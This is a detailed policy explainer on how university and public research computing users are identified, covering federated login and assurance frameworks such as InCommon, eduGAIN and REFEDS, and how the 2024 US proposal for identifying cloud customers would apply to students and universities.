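# Identity verification for university, academic and public research compute users

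## How academic users get computing and what an identity check establishes

Universities, publicly funded supercomputer centres and cloud companies all supply computing power for research and study, and most of the people who use it never sign a contract for it. A commercial cloud customer opens an account, agrees to terms and pays the bill, whereas a doctoral student usually logs in with a university username and uses machines that her supervisor, her university or a funding agency has arranged for her. This difference matters to governments that want suppliers of advanced computing to know who uses it, much as know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to know who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending KYC to companies that rent out the computing needed to train AI models, and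 in 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed an identification rule for cloud companies' foreign customers.

When the customer is a university with tens of thousands of people, a supplier has to work out whose identity to check and whether the university has already checked it. The answers depend on how the person got access to the computer and what the check should establish.

### Four routes to a machine

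On a campus cluster, the university owns the machine, issues the login, and teaches or employs the user. The account holder is also the end user, and someone at the university has usually seen their identity document. Van Dijk, Kuba and colleagues (2025), in *eID assurance model suitability assessment*, describe students handing passports and other official documents to admissions, and staff showing theirs to the personnel office. They rate this vetting as generally well managed.

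The weak point is the hand-over between offices. Bieber (2021), in *REFEDS Assurance Framework Implementation Guidance for the InCommon Federation*, warned US universities that the "chain of custody" breaks if the IT department issues a login without confirming that the person asking for it is the one the personnel office vetted. Bieber gives the example of a business student with a part-time job in procurement. The personnel office inspected her driving licence in 2019 but did not record the check, so her university could vouch for her identity only at a low level.

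A university's contract with a commercial cloud separates the account holder from the end user. Stanford University's *Cloud Account Management* service brokers accounts with Amazon, Microsoft or Google for faculty, staff and students, while the university keeps central oversight of accounts and billing. The University of Oregon's *Cloud Account Request* form asks for the purpose of the account, the person responsible for it and the person who approves the charges, but it does not identify everyone who will log in. Users of Michigan State University's *Cloud Services* sign in with their ordinary university username.

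The cloud company can accept not knowing the student's name because its contract makes the university responsible for what the student does. Under the standard customer agreement of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a customer is responsible for anything it permits another person to do, and must immediately suspend an end user when it learns of a violation. A large university may negotiate its own terms. Only the university is likely to have seen the student's passport.

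Research credits are prepaid or donated computing. What the provider knows about the user depends on which account receives them. The university is the account holder when a researcher spends credits through a university account, but she is both account holder and end user when she spends them through her own. The University of Wisconsin–Madison warns its researchers that an account opened directly with Google or AWS is a personal agreement with the vendor, outside the university's contracts. Quite possibly, nobody has seen an identity document from the holder of such an account. As of 2023, US cloud companies had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before providing advanced AI computing (Egan and Heim 2023). The body that awards the credits may have checked the researcher's affiliation, but the cloud company does not necessarily receive the result.

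An allocation on a national machine involves more parties. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds ACCESS, a programme that allocates time on machines owned and run by individual centres, known as resource providers. A principal investigator (PI), who must be a US-based researcher of at least graduate-student level, holds the allocation and adds users to it. These users may include undergraduates and colleagues abroad, though foreign users' place in the programme became disputed in 2026. Under rules that ACCESS tightened after an NSF notice of July 2025, each user needs an email address that matches a known organisation (not a Gmail address), and the PI must make sure that nobody on the project appears in federal publications that bar them from using US federal resources.

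New ACCESS users confirm a code sent by email, then either register by signing in with a university account (federated login) or set an ACCESS password and a second factor. They enter their own academic status, country of residence and citizenship, which became compulsory fields in autumn 2025 according to the University of Central Florida's *ACCESS Account Creation* (2025). None of the set-up steps ACCESS lists requires an identity document. If anyone has seen one, it is the user's institution, which for a collaborator abroad may be a university the resource provider has no dealings with.

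### Five questions in one phrase

People who speak of verifying a user's identity may have any of these questions in mind:

1. Is the person real and correctly named? (identity proofing)
2. Does the person logging in control the account? (authentication)
3. Does the person belong to the institution? (affiliation)
4. May the person use this machine? (authorisation)
5. Who is running this job? (attribution)

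Identity proofing has the most developed standard. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, divides it into three steps. An office collects enough evidence to single out one person among those it serves, confirms that the evidence is genuine and accurate, and confirms that the person presenting it is the person it was issued to. The guidelines also define three levels of assurance. At the lowest, applicants may state their own details, which the office then checks against credible sources. The middle level requires more evidence and a stricter check that it belongs to the applicant. The highest adds a face-to-face session with a trained agent and a biometric record such as a fingerprint. Even the highest level confirms identity only at the time of the check, so it does not establish who holds the password three years later.

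In NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, a successful login shows that someone possesses and controls the password, phone or key attached to an account. It does not show that the name on the account is real. Lewis, Seuss and West, writing for the US university network Internet2, distinguish confirming credentials from knowing who is using them, and mention "ghost students", fake enrolments that fraudsters use to collect financial aid. A ghost student can have a valid university login, and two-factor authentication will protect it as well as any other.

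A researcher's university affiliation can lapse while her identity remains verified and her login still works. GÉANT's *What is RAF* describes a framework universities use to tell outside services what checks they have done. It lists identity and attributes such as affiliation as separate components and leaves the strength of the login to other standards. Under the ACCESS rules, a retired scientist with no current affiliation may not use the machines, even if her identity is certain. According to ACCESS's *Creating Your Account*, a user in good standing can link a GitHub or Google account and log in with that, so a successful login is not evidence that she still belongs to her university.

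NIST's glossary defines authorisation as a decision to grant access, and the agency's proofing guidelines do not cover decisions about entitlement. ACCESS users must have no association with parties on five federal lists: state sponsors of terrorism, the Commerce Department's Entity List, the companies named under a 2021 executive order, and two lists from the Defense Department. Most entries are countries, companies and institutions. A passport establishes a user's citizenship but not her employer or funder, so even a flawless document check provides only part of the information needed for screening. Nor does screening establish identity, since a user who matches no entry may have registered under a false name.

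Attribution is hard to settle in advance because it concerns what happens after login. Van Dijk and colleagues found that, for technical reasons, a service using eIDAS 1.0, the EU's first system for using national electronic identities across borders, can check identity only while the user is logging in. If her status changes during a long computation, the service cannot withdraw access on that ground until she next logs in. The link between account and person also breaks when people share passwords or when a web portal runs many people's jobs through one account.

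### Why governments want checks and why researchers resist them

US export controls have limited China's purchases of advanced AI chips since October 2022, but Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that the controls did not at the time stop a Chinese organisation from renting the same chips through a cloud. Egan and Heim also cite fears of misuse, such as AI models that help non-experts design biological weapons. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that computing providers' records link usage to real people and allow investigators to attribute an incident afterwards. But Egan and Heim want a threshold that spares developers outside frontier AI, and Heim and colleagues focus on workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Few academic projects are close to that size, so this misuse argument is a weak reason to check academic users' identities. Tracing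 abuse and enforcing restricted-party lists are better reasons, because they apply to small jobs too.

Researchers' first objection concerns open science. ACCESS accepts only work that its users intend to publish, and a check meant to expose secret model training fits awkwardly with that condition, although a promise to publish does not stop anyone from diverting machine time to something else. A more practical objection is cost. *Solving Research and Education's Identity Proofing Puzzle Together* (Tracy, 2025) describes a meeting of US university identity staff. Participants said that many commercial proofing firms demand minimum volumes far above the size of an incoming student cohort, and that universities pay for the same work more than once because personnel offices, registrars and ID-card offices each run their own process. They also named international students among the hardest people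 to verify. In 2021, Bieber found that international collaborators could not use login.gov, the US government's login service and the fallback for researchers whose universities could not meet new federal health-data requirements. A uniform rule can therefore shut out a foreign colleague who lacks the right kind of document, even when nobody has doubts about her.

### Three policy options

Exemption means that a provider may admit an academic user with no identity check beyond whatever her institution does for its own purposes. No outside standard governs the institution's check, and the provider need not learn the result. A practical test is to suppose that the university carelessly enrolled someone who used a forged passport. If nobody has broken a rule of the computing programme, its users are exempt.

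Under delegated verification the provider still relies on the university, but the university must check each user to an agreed standard and tell the provider which users meet it. InCommon, the federation through which US universities vouch for their users to outside services, says a growing number of US government sites now work this way, including controlled-access data repositories at the National Institutes of Health. The standard at these sites is comparable to the middle level of NIST's scale. A university that vouched for the forger without doing the agreed checks would be in breach, but the penalty may be mild. As Bieber noted, only a contract makes a university legally liable for a false assurance, and without one the federation's last resort is to remove the university's login service. If there is no written standard, or the provider cannot tell which users meet it, the arrangement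 is an exemption, even if it is called delegated verification.

Applying the same checks as for commercial customers means that the provider, or a firm it hires, collects evidence from the end user, verifies it and keeps the record. The provider is then responsible for detecting a forged passport. The definition has to specify the end user because a KYC rule requires providers to identify their customers, and under a university's cloud contract the customer is the university. A cloud company could confirm the university's legal existence and billing address, as it would for any other corporate client, and still know nothing about the students, who would in effect be exempt.

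A programme can also take different approaches to different questions. Under its 2025 rules, ACCESS exempts users from identity proofing, applies its own test of affiliation using the email address, and makes the PI responsible for screening. The three labels refer to identity proofing unless otherwise stated.

### One student, four routes

Suppose a Turkish doctoral student in chemistry starts at a US university in August. The admissions office copies her passport, the card office inspects it again before giving her a campus card, and the IT department issues her username after seeing the card, so an unbroken series of checks links her username to her passport. She runs her first jobs on the campus cluster in September. In October she moves to a cloud account that the university opened for her research group. She wins donated credits in November and redeems them on an account in her own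 name, and in December her supervisor adds her to an ACCESS allocation.

| Route | Account or allocation holder | What the provider has on her | Who has seen her passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus cluster | The student | Username, student status and job logs, with the passport record in another office | The university, which is also the provider |
| University cloud contract | The university | At most a username in the access logs | The university only |
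| Credits on her own account | The student | Name, email address and any payment details, as she typed them | Nobody connected with the account |
| ACCESS allocation | Her supervisor, as PI | University email address, job logs, and the status, residence and citizenship she typed in | The university, and the resource provider only if it asks |

The cloud company has more personal details about her in November than in October, but the October account is better vouched for. Her university may not know that the November account exists. If she picks the wrong citizenship from the ACCESS menu, the set-up steps won't catch the mistake, even though the admissions office has her correct citizenship on file.

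Suppose next that she lends a labmate her password, and the labmate starts a job under her name that attacks an outside network. On the cluster, the university can look up the username. With the group's cloud account, AWS would turn to the university, which can match the login to her. A resource provider could reach her through ACCESS, the PI or the university. For the November account, the provider has only what she typed and whatever a card issuer can add. A passport check by the provider would not have identified the labmate on any of the four routes. It would have helped most to identify the account holder on the November account, and would have added little on the routes where the university already knows her.

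## How a university vouches for its users at login

Delegated verification needs a channel through which a university can tell an outside service who has signed in and how thoroughly it checked that person's identity. National login federations already provide one. A federation registers universities and services, publishes the technical details they need to recognise each other, and sets rules for both. The US federation, InCommon, says it connects more than 1,000 organisations. eduGAIN links the national federations, so a chemist in Ankara can use her university login at a service in Illinois. At the end of 2025 it covered 83 federations, 6,202 identity providers (the servers through which universities and similar bodies vouch for their users) and 3,906 services, according to *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator* (Kremers, Sidorova and colleagues, 2026).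 CILogon translates logins from this network into a format that research computing services accept.

According to InCommon (2025), services trust universities to authenticate users securely and describe them accurately, and universities trust services to respect users' privacy. Neither expectation specifies how thoroughly a university must verify its users' identities.

### From the menu to the account

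Suppose the Turkish doctoral student from the earlier example signs in to a research service through CILogon for the first time:

1. She picks her university from a menu. CILogon fills the menu from InCommon's register, which includes foreign institutions imported from eduGAIN.
2. CILogon sends her browser to the university's own login page, where she enters her password and any second factor. Neither CILogon nor the research service receives the password.
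3. The university's identity provider writes a statement about her, signs it cryptographically and returns it.
4. CILogon checks the signature against the public key that InCommon publishes for her university. A match shows that the statement came from that university and that nobody altered it on the way.
5. CILogon copies her details into a token and hands it to the research service.
6. The service looks for an account with her identifier, finds none and creates one. It then applies its own rules on what she may use.

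CILogon supports more than 5,000 identity providers. An institution's entry in the CILogon menu shows that its login server belongs to the network, but does not give anyone at the institution a compute allocation. This distinction is relevant to the institution list that Congress cited in the 2026 dispute over ACCESS.

CILogon also accepts sign-ins from Google, GitHub, Microsoft and ORCID, a registry of researchers. As far as CILogon's staff know, none of the four supports an assurance standard. A service that wants only users vetted by a university therefore has to leave these four off its login menu. Paying subscribers to CILogon can do this.

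### What the statement contains

A guide from InCommon explains the fields that a service can ask a university to send:

- a persistent identifier, either the same everywhere or a different pseudonym for each service
- the person's name
- an email address
- the home organisation
- the affiliation, such as student or staff
- the assurance level

None of these fields covers citizenship, present location, a second employer abroad or a match on a restricted-party list. A service that needs a user's citizenship must ask the user, as ACCESS does, or collect evidence itself. Adding citizenship to every login would also fit poorly with the federations' privacy rules, because most services, such as library catalogues, don't need it.

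Even the standard fields may be missing. CILogon guarantees a research service only two items, an identifier for the user and the name of the token's issuer. The rest depends on the university, which may send different details for faculty and students.

### Assurance levels

A service that receives a user's name and affiliation can't tell whether the university checked her passport or let her enter any name. Universities can report how they verified a user's identity in a standard way by using the REFEDS Assurance Framework, which comes from the international group where login federations agree on common rules. The framework is deliberately simple because many people in research and education considered NIST's guidelines and similar standards too complex, according to *Making Identity Assurance and Authentication Strength*.

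The current version, 2.0 (REFEDS, 2023), has three ranked levels. A university assigns a level to each person, not to the institution as a whole. A level can apply only to a single living human being, so a university cannot claim one for a shared account.

| REFEDS level | Evidence | Check | Issuing the login | Level in NIST's third revision that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None; the person states her own name | She is a human being and controls the contact details she gave | By a route that can be assumed to reach only her | Lowest, plus a check that she is a human being |
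| Medium | A valid, nationally recognised document, or a written attestation from an authority the university accepts | As for low; the document also looks genuine and appears to be hers | As for low | Middle or highest |
| High | As for medium | As for medium; staff also test any security features and confirm with a trusted source that the identity exists | Only into her own hands | Middle or highest |

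At every level, the university must follow a documented procedure and record when it checked each person. A separate value, "local-enterprise", means that the university would trust the same checks for its own critical systems, such as payroll or student records. A service that receives this value learns something about how much risk the university accepts, but not which documents anyone inspected.

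REFEDS medium is weaker than NIST's middle level, despite the similar names. A clerk can meet the requirements for medium by looking at a passport and finding it plausible. A university that meets NIST's middle level may claim REFEDS high, but REFEDS has no rule for claiming a NIST level for users at high, although van Dijk and colleagues call REFEDS high broadly comparable to NIST's top two levels. A US agency that requires the middle NIST level therefore has to decide for itself whether REFEDS high is good enough. The REFEDS mapping refers to the third revision of NIST's guidelines, which NIST replaced in 2025 with a version that requires more at the lowest level.

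### How many universities send a level

Nobody seems to have a full count, and CILogon says it knows of no data on adoption across the federations. The best figures come from LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland whose operators wanted at least REFEDS medium from users arriving through the MyAccessID login service. *The journey to knowing your users* (Adomeit, 2023) reports that adoption among identity providers was about 15% when the project first tracked it and later reached 23%. These institutions had researchers who wanted time on a machine that required an assurance level, so I expect the share across all of eduGAIN was lower.

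In December 2025, van Dijk and colleagues still called support for the framework poor. They gave two reasons: campus identity systems are older than the framework and rarely store the information it needs, and universities seldom receive outside users, so they have little sense of why a service would want an assurance level. Adomeit found that administrators struggled to turn the requirements in the framework's first version into decisions about their own procedures, and that supercomputer access involved too few people to justify the work. In a history of its earlier assurance programme, InCommon describes a similar chicken-and-egg problem that arose from a disconnect between federal agencies and campuses.

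Pressure on US universities has since grown. West and Lewis explain in *Internet2 Helping Campuses with Identity Proofing* (2026) that the National Institutes of Health requires institutions that use its controlled-access data to verify researchers at a higher level by January 2027. In September 2026 Internet2 announced a shared proofing service, NET+ Persona, partly to help universities meet federal mandates. Work elsewhere is at an earlier stage. The UK federation's *Invitation for collaboration on the REFEDS Assurance Framework* (2026) asked institutions to find out whether the framework was relevant to them. A draft plan from eduGAIN would require every identity provider to support the framework's basic declaration by the end of 2026. Its drafters discussed a delay into 2027 and had not agreed on a minimum level.

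Under the earlier definitions, a provider that accepts a login without an assurance level has exempted the user from identity proofing, even if her university checked her passport.

### What universities check at enrolment and hiring

Universities know more about their users than the missing levels suggest. Van Dijk and colleagues note that EU labour law requires personnel offices to check new employees against national identity documents. US employers must likewise inspect each new employee's documents for Form I-9, the federal record of identity and permission to work. They must accept documents that reasonably appear to be genuine and to belong to the person. This check is close to the REFEDS test for medium. It covers doctoral students with paid teaching posts but not undergraduates without campus jobs.

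The decisive identity check for students often happens at the campus card office. Stanford University sends the value "medium" for people who have a card number on file and "low" for those who don't. Adopting the framework this way takes little extra work because the university reuses a check it already makes. Online students may never visit a card office, and universities increasingly hire outside firms to check their documents remotely.

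Before a foreign student can apply for the usual US study visa, her university enters her name, birth date and citizenship in SEVIS, the federal database of foreign students. The university must keep the entry current while she studies. A consular officer and a border officer also examine her passport. The Turkish student's identity is therefore probably better documented than that of an American classmate who applied online. But the SEVIS entry begins with details the university supplied, so it is not fully independent evidence. It also helps a computing provider only if the university links it to her username and sends the provider an assurance level.

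### Where the vouching fails

Guests and alumni are the hardest group to vouch for. A visiting scholar may have a username because a professor sponsored it, without having gone through the personnel or admissions office. REFEDS lets a university promise that it keeps affiliations up to date, but the promise covers only faculty, students, staff, employees and members, not alumni or other affiliations. A service can limit the risk by admitting only users with certain affiliations, but it will then turn away some genuine visitors.

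People who leave a university can keep their access for months without anyone breaking a rule. A university that makes the promise must pass on a change of affiliation within 31 days, or within one working day under a stricter option. This period starts when the university updates its own records, and REFEDS lets the university decide on grace periods. If a student graduates in May and her university extends student status to the end of the next semester, she may still appear as a student to a service until December, and for up to 31 days after that. The framework does not require the university to close her account at any point. A smaller problem is that CILogon overwrites a stored detail only when a university sends a new, non-empty value, so an affiliation that the university stops sending stays on file.

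Some universities also reuse usernames, so a new student could gain access to a previous user's supercomputer account if it is still open. REFEDS allows reuse after a gap of a year if the university declares it, and advises services to close accounts that have been idle that long.

A thief who steals a password also gets the victim's assurance level, because the university signs the same statement whoever typed the password. GÉANT's *Incident Response in eduGAIN* (2026) lists large-scale misuse of compromised identities among the cases that eduGAIN's security team has handled. REFEDS recommends that services that need high assurance also require a second factor. The weak point then becomes the help desk, where an impostor can claim to be locked out. West and Lewis name help desks among the places that need consistent identity checks. Under the REFEDS rules, a user replacing a lost login must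 use another one already tied to them or repeat the identity check, but those rules bind only universities that claim an assurance level.

Standards also differ between countries. The Latvian federation, LAIFE (2023), has its own assurance profile, which it says can be mapped to the first REFEDS version under certain conditions but is not interchangeable with it. Universities may still send levels under that first version, which accepted several outside standards, and the level does not show which one a university followed. When a university sends no level, an intermediary login service may assign one. KIT, a German research university, describes an intermediary that does this after assessing the identity provider. Researchers can then keep working, but their level is based on an assessment of their institution rather than on evidence about them.

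### Incident response and its limits

The federations respond to stolen and misused accounts mainly through Sirtfi, a set of commitments on security incidents. An organisation that adopts it declares, based on its own assessment, that it maintains its systems securely, keeps usable logs, names a security contact and will help others investigate. Sirtfi makes it easier to trace a job to an account and have the account closed, but it does not establish who the user is.

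Adoption of Sirtfi depends heavily on whether a federation requires it. InCommon requires Sirtfi for membership, as Internet2's *InCommon Round-Up* notes, and nearly all its identity providers have declared it. In an October 2025 analysis by eduGAIN (2025), 1,399 of 6,194 identity providers worldwide (23%) had done so. Without the US and Dutch federations, the share falls to about 12%.

A declaration is of little use if nobody answers the email, so eduGAIN's security team tests the federations' own contacts every year. In late 2025 it wrote to 61 federations and asked each to follow a link and solve a simple sum (eduGAIN, 2025). Only 36 did so within a week, the lowest rate so far, though 35 of them replied within a day. The organisers suspect that the sum, which was new, put some people off.

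| Federation | Identity providers declaring Sirtfi, October 2025 | Federation answered the late 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| SURFconext (Netherlands) | 193 of 193 | Yes |
| InCommon (US) | 574 of 580 | Yes |
| AAF (Australia) | 38 of 39 | No |
| DFN-AAI (Germany) | 58 of 370 | Yes |
| UK federation | 33 of 694 | No |
| CARSI (China) | 1 of 655 | Yes |
| YETKİM (Turkey) | 0 of 165 | Not tested |

The two measures don't match. Australia's federation did not pass the test despite near-universal Sirtfi adoption, while China's passed with almost none. The test covers only the federation's own mailbox, so it cannot show how a particular university would respond. A missing declaration also doesn't prove that a university checks identities badly. A provider that wants to rely on a foreign university needs to look at that university's own record.

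eduGAIN has started to attach penalties. Vaghetti (2025), in *eduGAIN Update*, told federations to name a security contact by the end of 2025 or face technical suspension. At that point, in early December, 65 of the 83 had complied, and Kremers and colleagues put the figure at 81 for the end of the year. The rule binds federations, and eduGAIN has yet to impose an equivalent one on individual universities.

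Exercises have exposed more practical problems. A simulated incident that InCommon ran over several days in 2025 revealed gaps between campus identity teams and security teams, as well as inconsistent handling of confidentiality markings, according to GÉANT (2026). In a German test by DFN-Verein (2026), universities responded at a higher rate than the services that rely on them. A computing provider that delegates identity checks must therefore also meet its own responsibilities under the arrangement.

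If someone stole the Turkish student's password and used it on several machines abroad, her university would report the theft to InCommon, which would report it to eduGAIN's security team. eduGAIN's response handbook centralises reports this way so that other victims hear of an incident sooner. The team only coordinates, because eduGAIN's charter leaves action to the affected organisations and their federations. The university therefore has to block the login, and each computing centre has to stop the thief's jobs.

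## The 2024 US cloud customer identification proposal applied to a university

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require cloud companies to identify their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed it in January 2024. The proposal contains no academic exemption, but it would leave most foreign students at US universities unchecked because BIS counts anyone located in the United States as a US person.

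### What a cloud company would have to do

The proposal is based on two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, concerns foreign hackers who rent US servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. The second, from October 2023, added foreign customers who train large AI models, and foreign firms that resell US cloud services.

The proposal covers infrastructure as a service, meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their own choice. Free and trial offerings count, so an account that runs on donated credits would still be covered. Each US provider would have to write and follow a customer identification programme:

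1. The provider asks each prospective customer for enough information to tell whether the customer and any beneficial owners are US persons.
2. If they all are, the rest of the rule does not apply to the account.
3. If any of them is foreign, the provider collects a fixed set of data and verifies the foreign party's identity before opening the account.
4. If verification fails, the provider follows its written procedure, which may mean refusing the customer, restricting the account or closing it.
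5. The provider keeps the records for at least two years after the account closes or was last used, and certifies its programme to Commerce every year.

The fixed set consists of a name, an address, the places where the customer will use the service, the means and source of payment, an email address, a telephone number, and the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the time of each access. An organisation must also give the jurisdiction it was formed in and the names of its beneficial owners. BIS left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

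Providers could verify identity with documents, by other means or both, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" that they knew who the customer was. This standard is much less specific than the NIST levels described earlier. BIS asked for comments on whether to refer to NIST's guidelines, but did not require any level. It estimated that identifying a customer, verifying the details and keeping the record would take an employee 20 minutes on average.

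The definitions determine most of the results for universities:

| Term | Proposed meaning | Consequence for a university |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A formal business relationship for supplying the service, with recorded transactions | A student's username inside the university's account is probably not an account |
| Customer | The person or organisation that contracts with the provider | The university under its own contract, the student under hers |
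| US person | A citizen or permanent resident, an organisation formed under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone located in the US | A foreign student qualifies while she is in the country |
| Foreign person | Anyone else | A Turkish citizen taking a US university's online course from Ankara |
| Beneficial owner | An individual with substantial control of the customer, or at least 25% of its ownership | Students have neither |
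| Reseller | The holder of an account set up so that it can offer the service to a third party | Possibly a university that shares cloud time with partners |

### Training reports and the exemption for abuse deterrence

The proposal would also require a provider to report to Commerce within 15 days of learning of a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to find out. The report would identify the foreign person and give the estimated number of computing operations, the expected training dates and the security arrangements for the trained model. BIS planned to set the technical conditions for such a model in later interpretive rules.

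Providers could avoid the identification programme, but not the training reports, by running an approved abuse-deterrence programme. They would look for warning signs, such as suspicious identity evidence or unusual account activity, and respond by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police. Senior management would have to approve the programme, and the provider would have to train staff to run it. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperates with investigators and has joined a consortium for detecting abuse when deciding whether to grant the exemption. It could revoke the exemption at any time.

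### Status in December 2026

The rule appears never to have gone beyond a proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025. There is no sign that Commerce has finalised or formally withdrawn it since.

The proposal relied on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports and the foreign reseller duties. The 2021 order, which is the source of the basic identification duty, rests on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. The president has extended that emergency to April 1, 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). Commerce could therefore return to customer identification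 without reviving the AI provisions. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips works through export licences for data centres, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

No university has duties under the 2024 proposal today. The proposal is still useful because it is the most detailed US attempt to write know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing, and the cases below show how such rules would apply to academic users.

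### A US university's enterprise account

In October, the Turkish doctoral student from the earlier example works in her university's cloud account. The university signed the contract, so it is the customer, and it is a US person because it was formed under US law. The cloud provider would have no duty to learn the student's name or whether she is a US person, though she would be one while in the country. The same would apply to foreign engineers at a company in Ohio, so universities would get no special treatment.

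The proposal's effect is less certain if someone abroad helps run the university. Universities generally have no shareholders, so usually nobody would meet the 25% ownership test. But BIS did not define "substantial control" and asked for comments on what it should mean. A foreign trustee who lives abroad might have substantial control, although one vote on a large board seems like weak control. If the trustee did qualify, the provider would have to verify the trustee's identity, but still not the students'.

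The rule is less clear about users abroad. It exempts an account opened "for use by" a US person, but BIS explains that verification is required again if the customer resells part of the account to a foreign person. An online student in Ankara is a foreign person who uses the university's account. The most natural reading is that the university is using the account through its student and has resold nothing. However, the 2021 order required Commerce to specify checks for foreign "sub-lessees", and BIS did not say whether a student could be one.

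### A foreign student's personal account

In November the student opens her own account to spend donated credits. She is now the customer, but she is a US person as long as she is in the United States, so the provider does not have to collect the full set of data.

The proposal is inconsistent about how a provider should confirm that a customer is a US person. BIS explains that providers need not verify the identity of US persons, but the rule itself would require "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be one. A US street address and a US internet address might be enough, or the provider might have to see a document. The student's American classmates would face the same uncertainty, because they too would have to show that they are US persons.

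Her status changes when she travels. If she finishes her degree and moves back to Ankara, she becomes a foreign person, although her account and passport stay the same. An American student who spent the year in Ankara would remain a US person throughout. The rule would require providers to recheck customers' information periodically, but it sets no interval, and customers would have to report a change unprompted only when they add beneficial owners. If she had opened the account in Ankara before starting her degree, she would have needed full verification from the start.

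Once she is abroad, a university login with a high REFEDS assurance level might give the provider a reasonable belief about her identity, because the proposed rule permits methods other than documents and BIS asked whether digital identification should count. But the login would not give the provider her home address, telephone number or payment details, and the provider would still be responsible for the result. The proposal does not rule out delegated verification, but it sets no standard for it and does not protect a provider that relies on a careless university.

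### A foreign university

A US cloud company would have to verify the identity of a university in Ankara that contracts with it, because the university is a foreign customer. The university could easily supply most of the required data, but its beneficial owners would be harder to name, because a public university might be under the substantial control of its rector, its board or a government ministry. Once the provider had verified the institution and these individuals, it would have no general duty to identify the students who log in. It would hold IP addresses and access times, but tracing the people behind a shared account would still require the university's records.

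This result depends on the university not being a reseller. The proposal defines a foreign reseller as a foreign person who opens an account to supply the service, "in whole or in part, to a third party". BIS did not say whether an institution's own students are third parties. If they are, the university would need its own identification programme for them, and the cloud company would have to certify that programme to Commerce every year. The company would also have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the university had not corrected failings in its programme. Foreign universities would then face a strict form of delegated verification, while US universities could still use their accounts without any identity check by the provider. BIS probably did not intend this, because its examples and cost estimates concern companies.

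Another gap concerns contracts with a US cloud company's local subsidiary. BIS states that a foreign subsidiary is not a US provider, but the subsidiary might be a foreign reseller of its parent's services. Whether it is would depend on how the company arranged its accounts, which an outside university may not know.

The proposal would also let Commerce restrict or ban accounts for foreign persons in a country from which many people use US cloud services for cyberattacks. A university in that country could lose access even if its identity checks were excellent. A student from that country who lived in Illinois would not be a foreign person for this purpose.

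### A US university that shares cloud time with partners

A US university that resells cloud services would itself count as a provider. It would have to determine which of its customers were US persons, verify the identity of the foreign ones, keep records and certify its customer identification programme each year. It could agree with the cloud company to use that company's programme instead of writing its own, but it would still have to identify its customers. BIS estimated that the annual review and certification would take 8 to 24 hours. Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

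The university's duties would depend heavily on where its partners are. It would need to do little for a community college in Ohio after establishing that the college is a US person. A laboratory in Ankara would be a foreign customer, so the university would need to collect its address and payment details and identify its beneficial owners.

BIS did not draw a clear line between reselling and ordinary collaboration. A reseller need only "offer" the service to a third party, and the definition of the service includes free offerings, so a university could be a reseller without charging anything. But an account requires a formal business relationship. A university that signs an agreement to supply computing to a partner's staff looks like a reseller, while a university where a professor adds one foreign co-author to a project probably is not, since the co-author has no contract for computing.

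A university that sells time on its own cluster to outside laboratories could also be a provider, even if it has never dealt with a commercial cloud, because the definition does not require a provider to be a company or to make a profit.

### The nearest thing to an academic exemption

The BIS proposal would let Commerce exempt "any specific type of Account or lessee", which could include university accounts. Commerce would need to find that security practices deterred abuse of those accounts, so the value of academic research would not be enough. A cloud company could apply for an exemption covering its academic customers, but a university could apply only if it were itself a provider.

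BIS considered excluding small entities from the proposed rule but rejected the idea, reasoning that attackers could use even a small unregulated provider to threaten the wider network. The same objection could apply to a small university that sells computing time.

BIS probably did not think about universities when it wrote the reseller provisions. Its lower estimate of the number of affected organisations was 25 cloud providers, and its upper estimate of 1,837 added every US firm classed as a telecommunications reseller. Neither figure includes universities that share computing with partners.

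### What commenters asked for

We found no comments from universities or their associations. The comments discussed here come from industry groups, a large cloud company and think tanks.

BSA, a software industry association, wanted customer checks aimed at the most capable AI models. It also asked Commerce to implement the two executive orders separately and to clarify which products count as infrastructure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order, arguing that know-your-customer checks are costly, hard on small businesses and ineffective against abuse at scale. Friedman reports in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024) that Microsoft wanted to reduce the data that providers must collect. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF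 supported the goal of keeping foreign attackers off US clouds but argued that the proposed measures would not achieve it.

Cloud companies have an interest in lighter duties, but their doubts about the effectiveness of identity checks are not merely self-interested. When BIS consulted on the 2021 order, some respondents had already warned that capable attackers would evade the checks.

IST, a security and technology think tank, consulted industry and people with experience of KYC in financial services to study how providers might earn the abuse-deterrence exemption, including through a consortium. Under BIS's plan, a consortium would develop shared tools for detecting abuse and help smaller providers use them. That could suit universities that resell computing, since the login federations already have a channel for reporting stolen accounts. But such a consortium looks for suspicious behaviour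 and does not tell a provider who its users are. Some respondents to the earlier consultation opposed any exemption because they thought it would defeat the purpose of the 2021 order.

### Exempting users by scale

Academic users might also escape identity checks because they use too little computing to matter. Egan and Heim's proposed threshold rests on this idea and would change with the technology. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can estimate how much computing a job has used, and whether it is a large training run, mostly from information they already have. If so, a provider could notice a very large job without knowing who every small user is.

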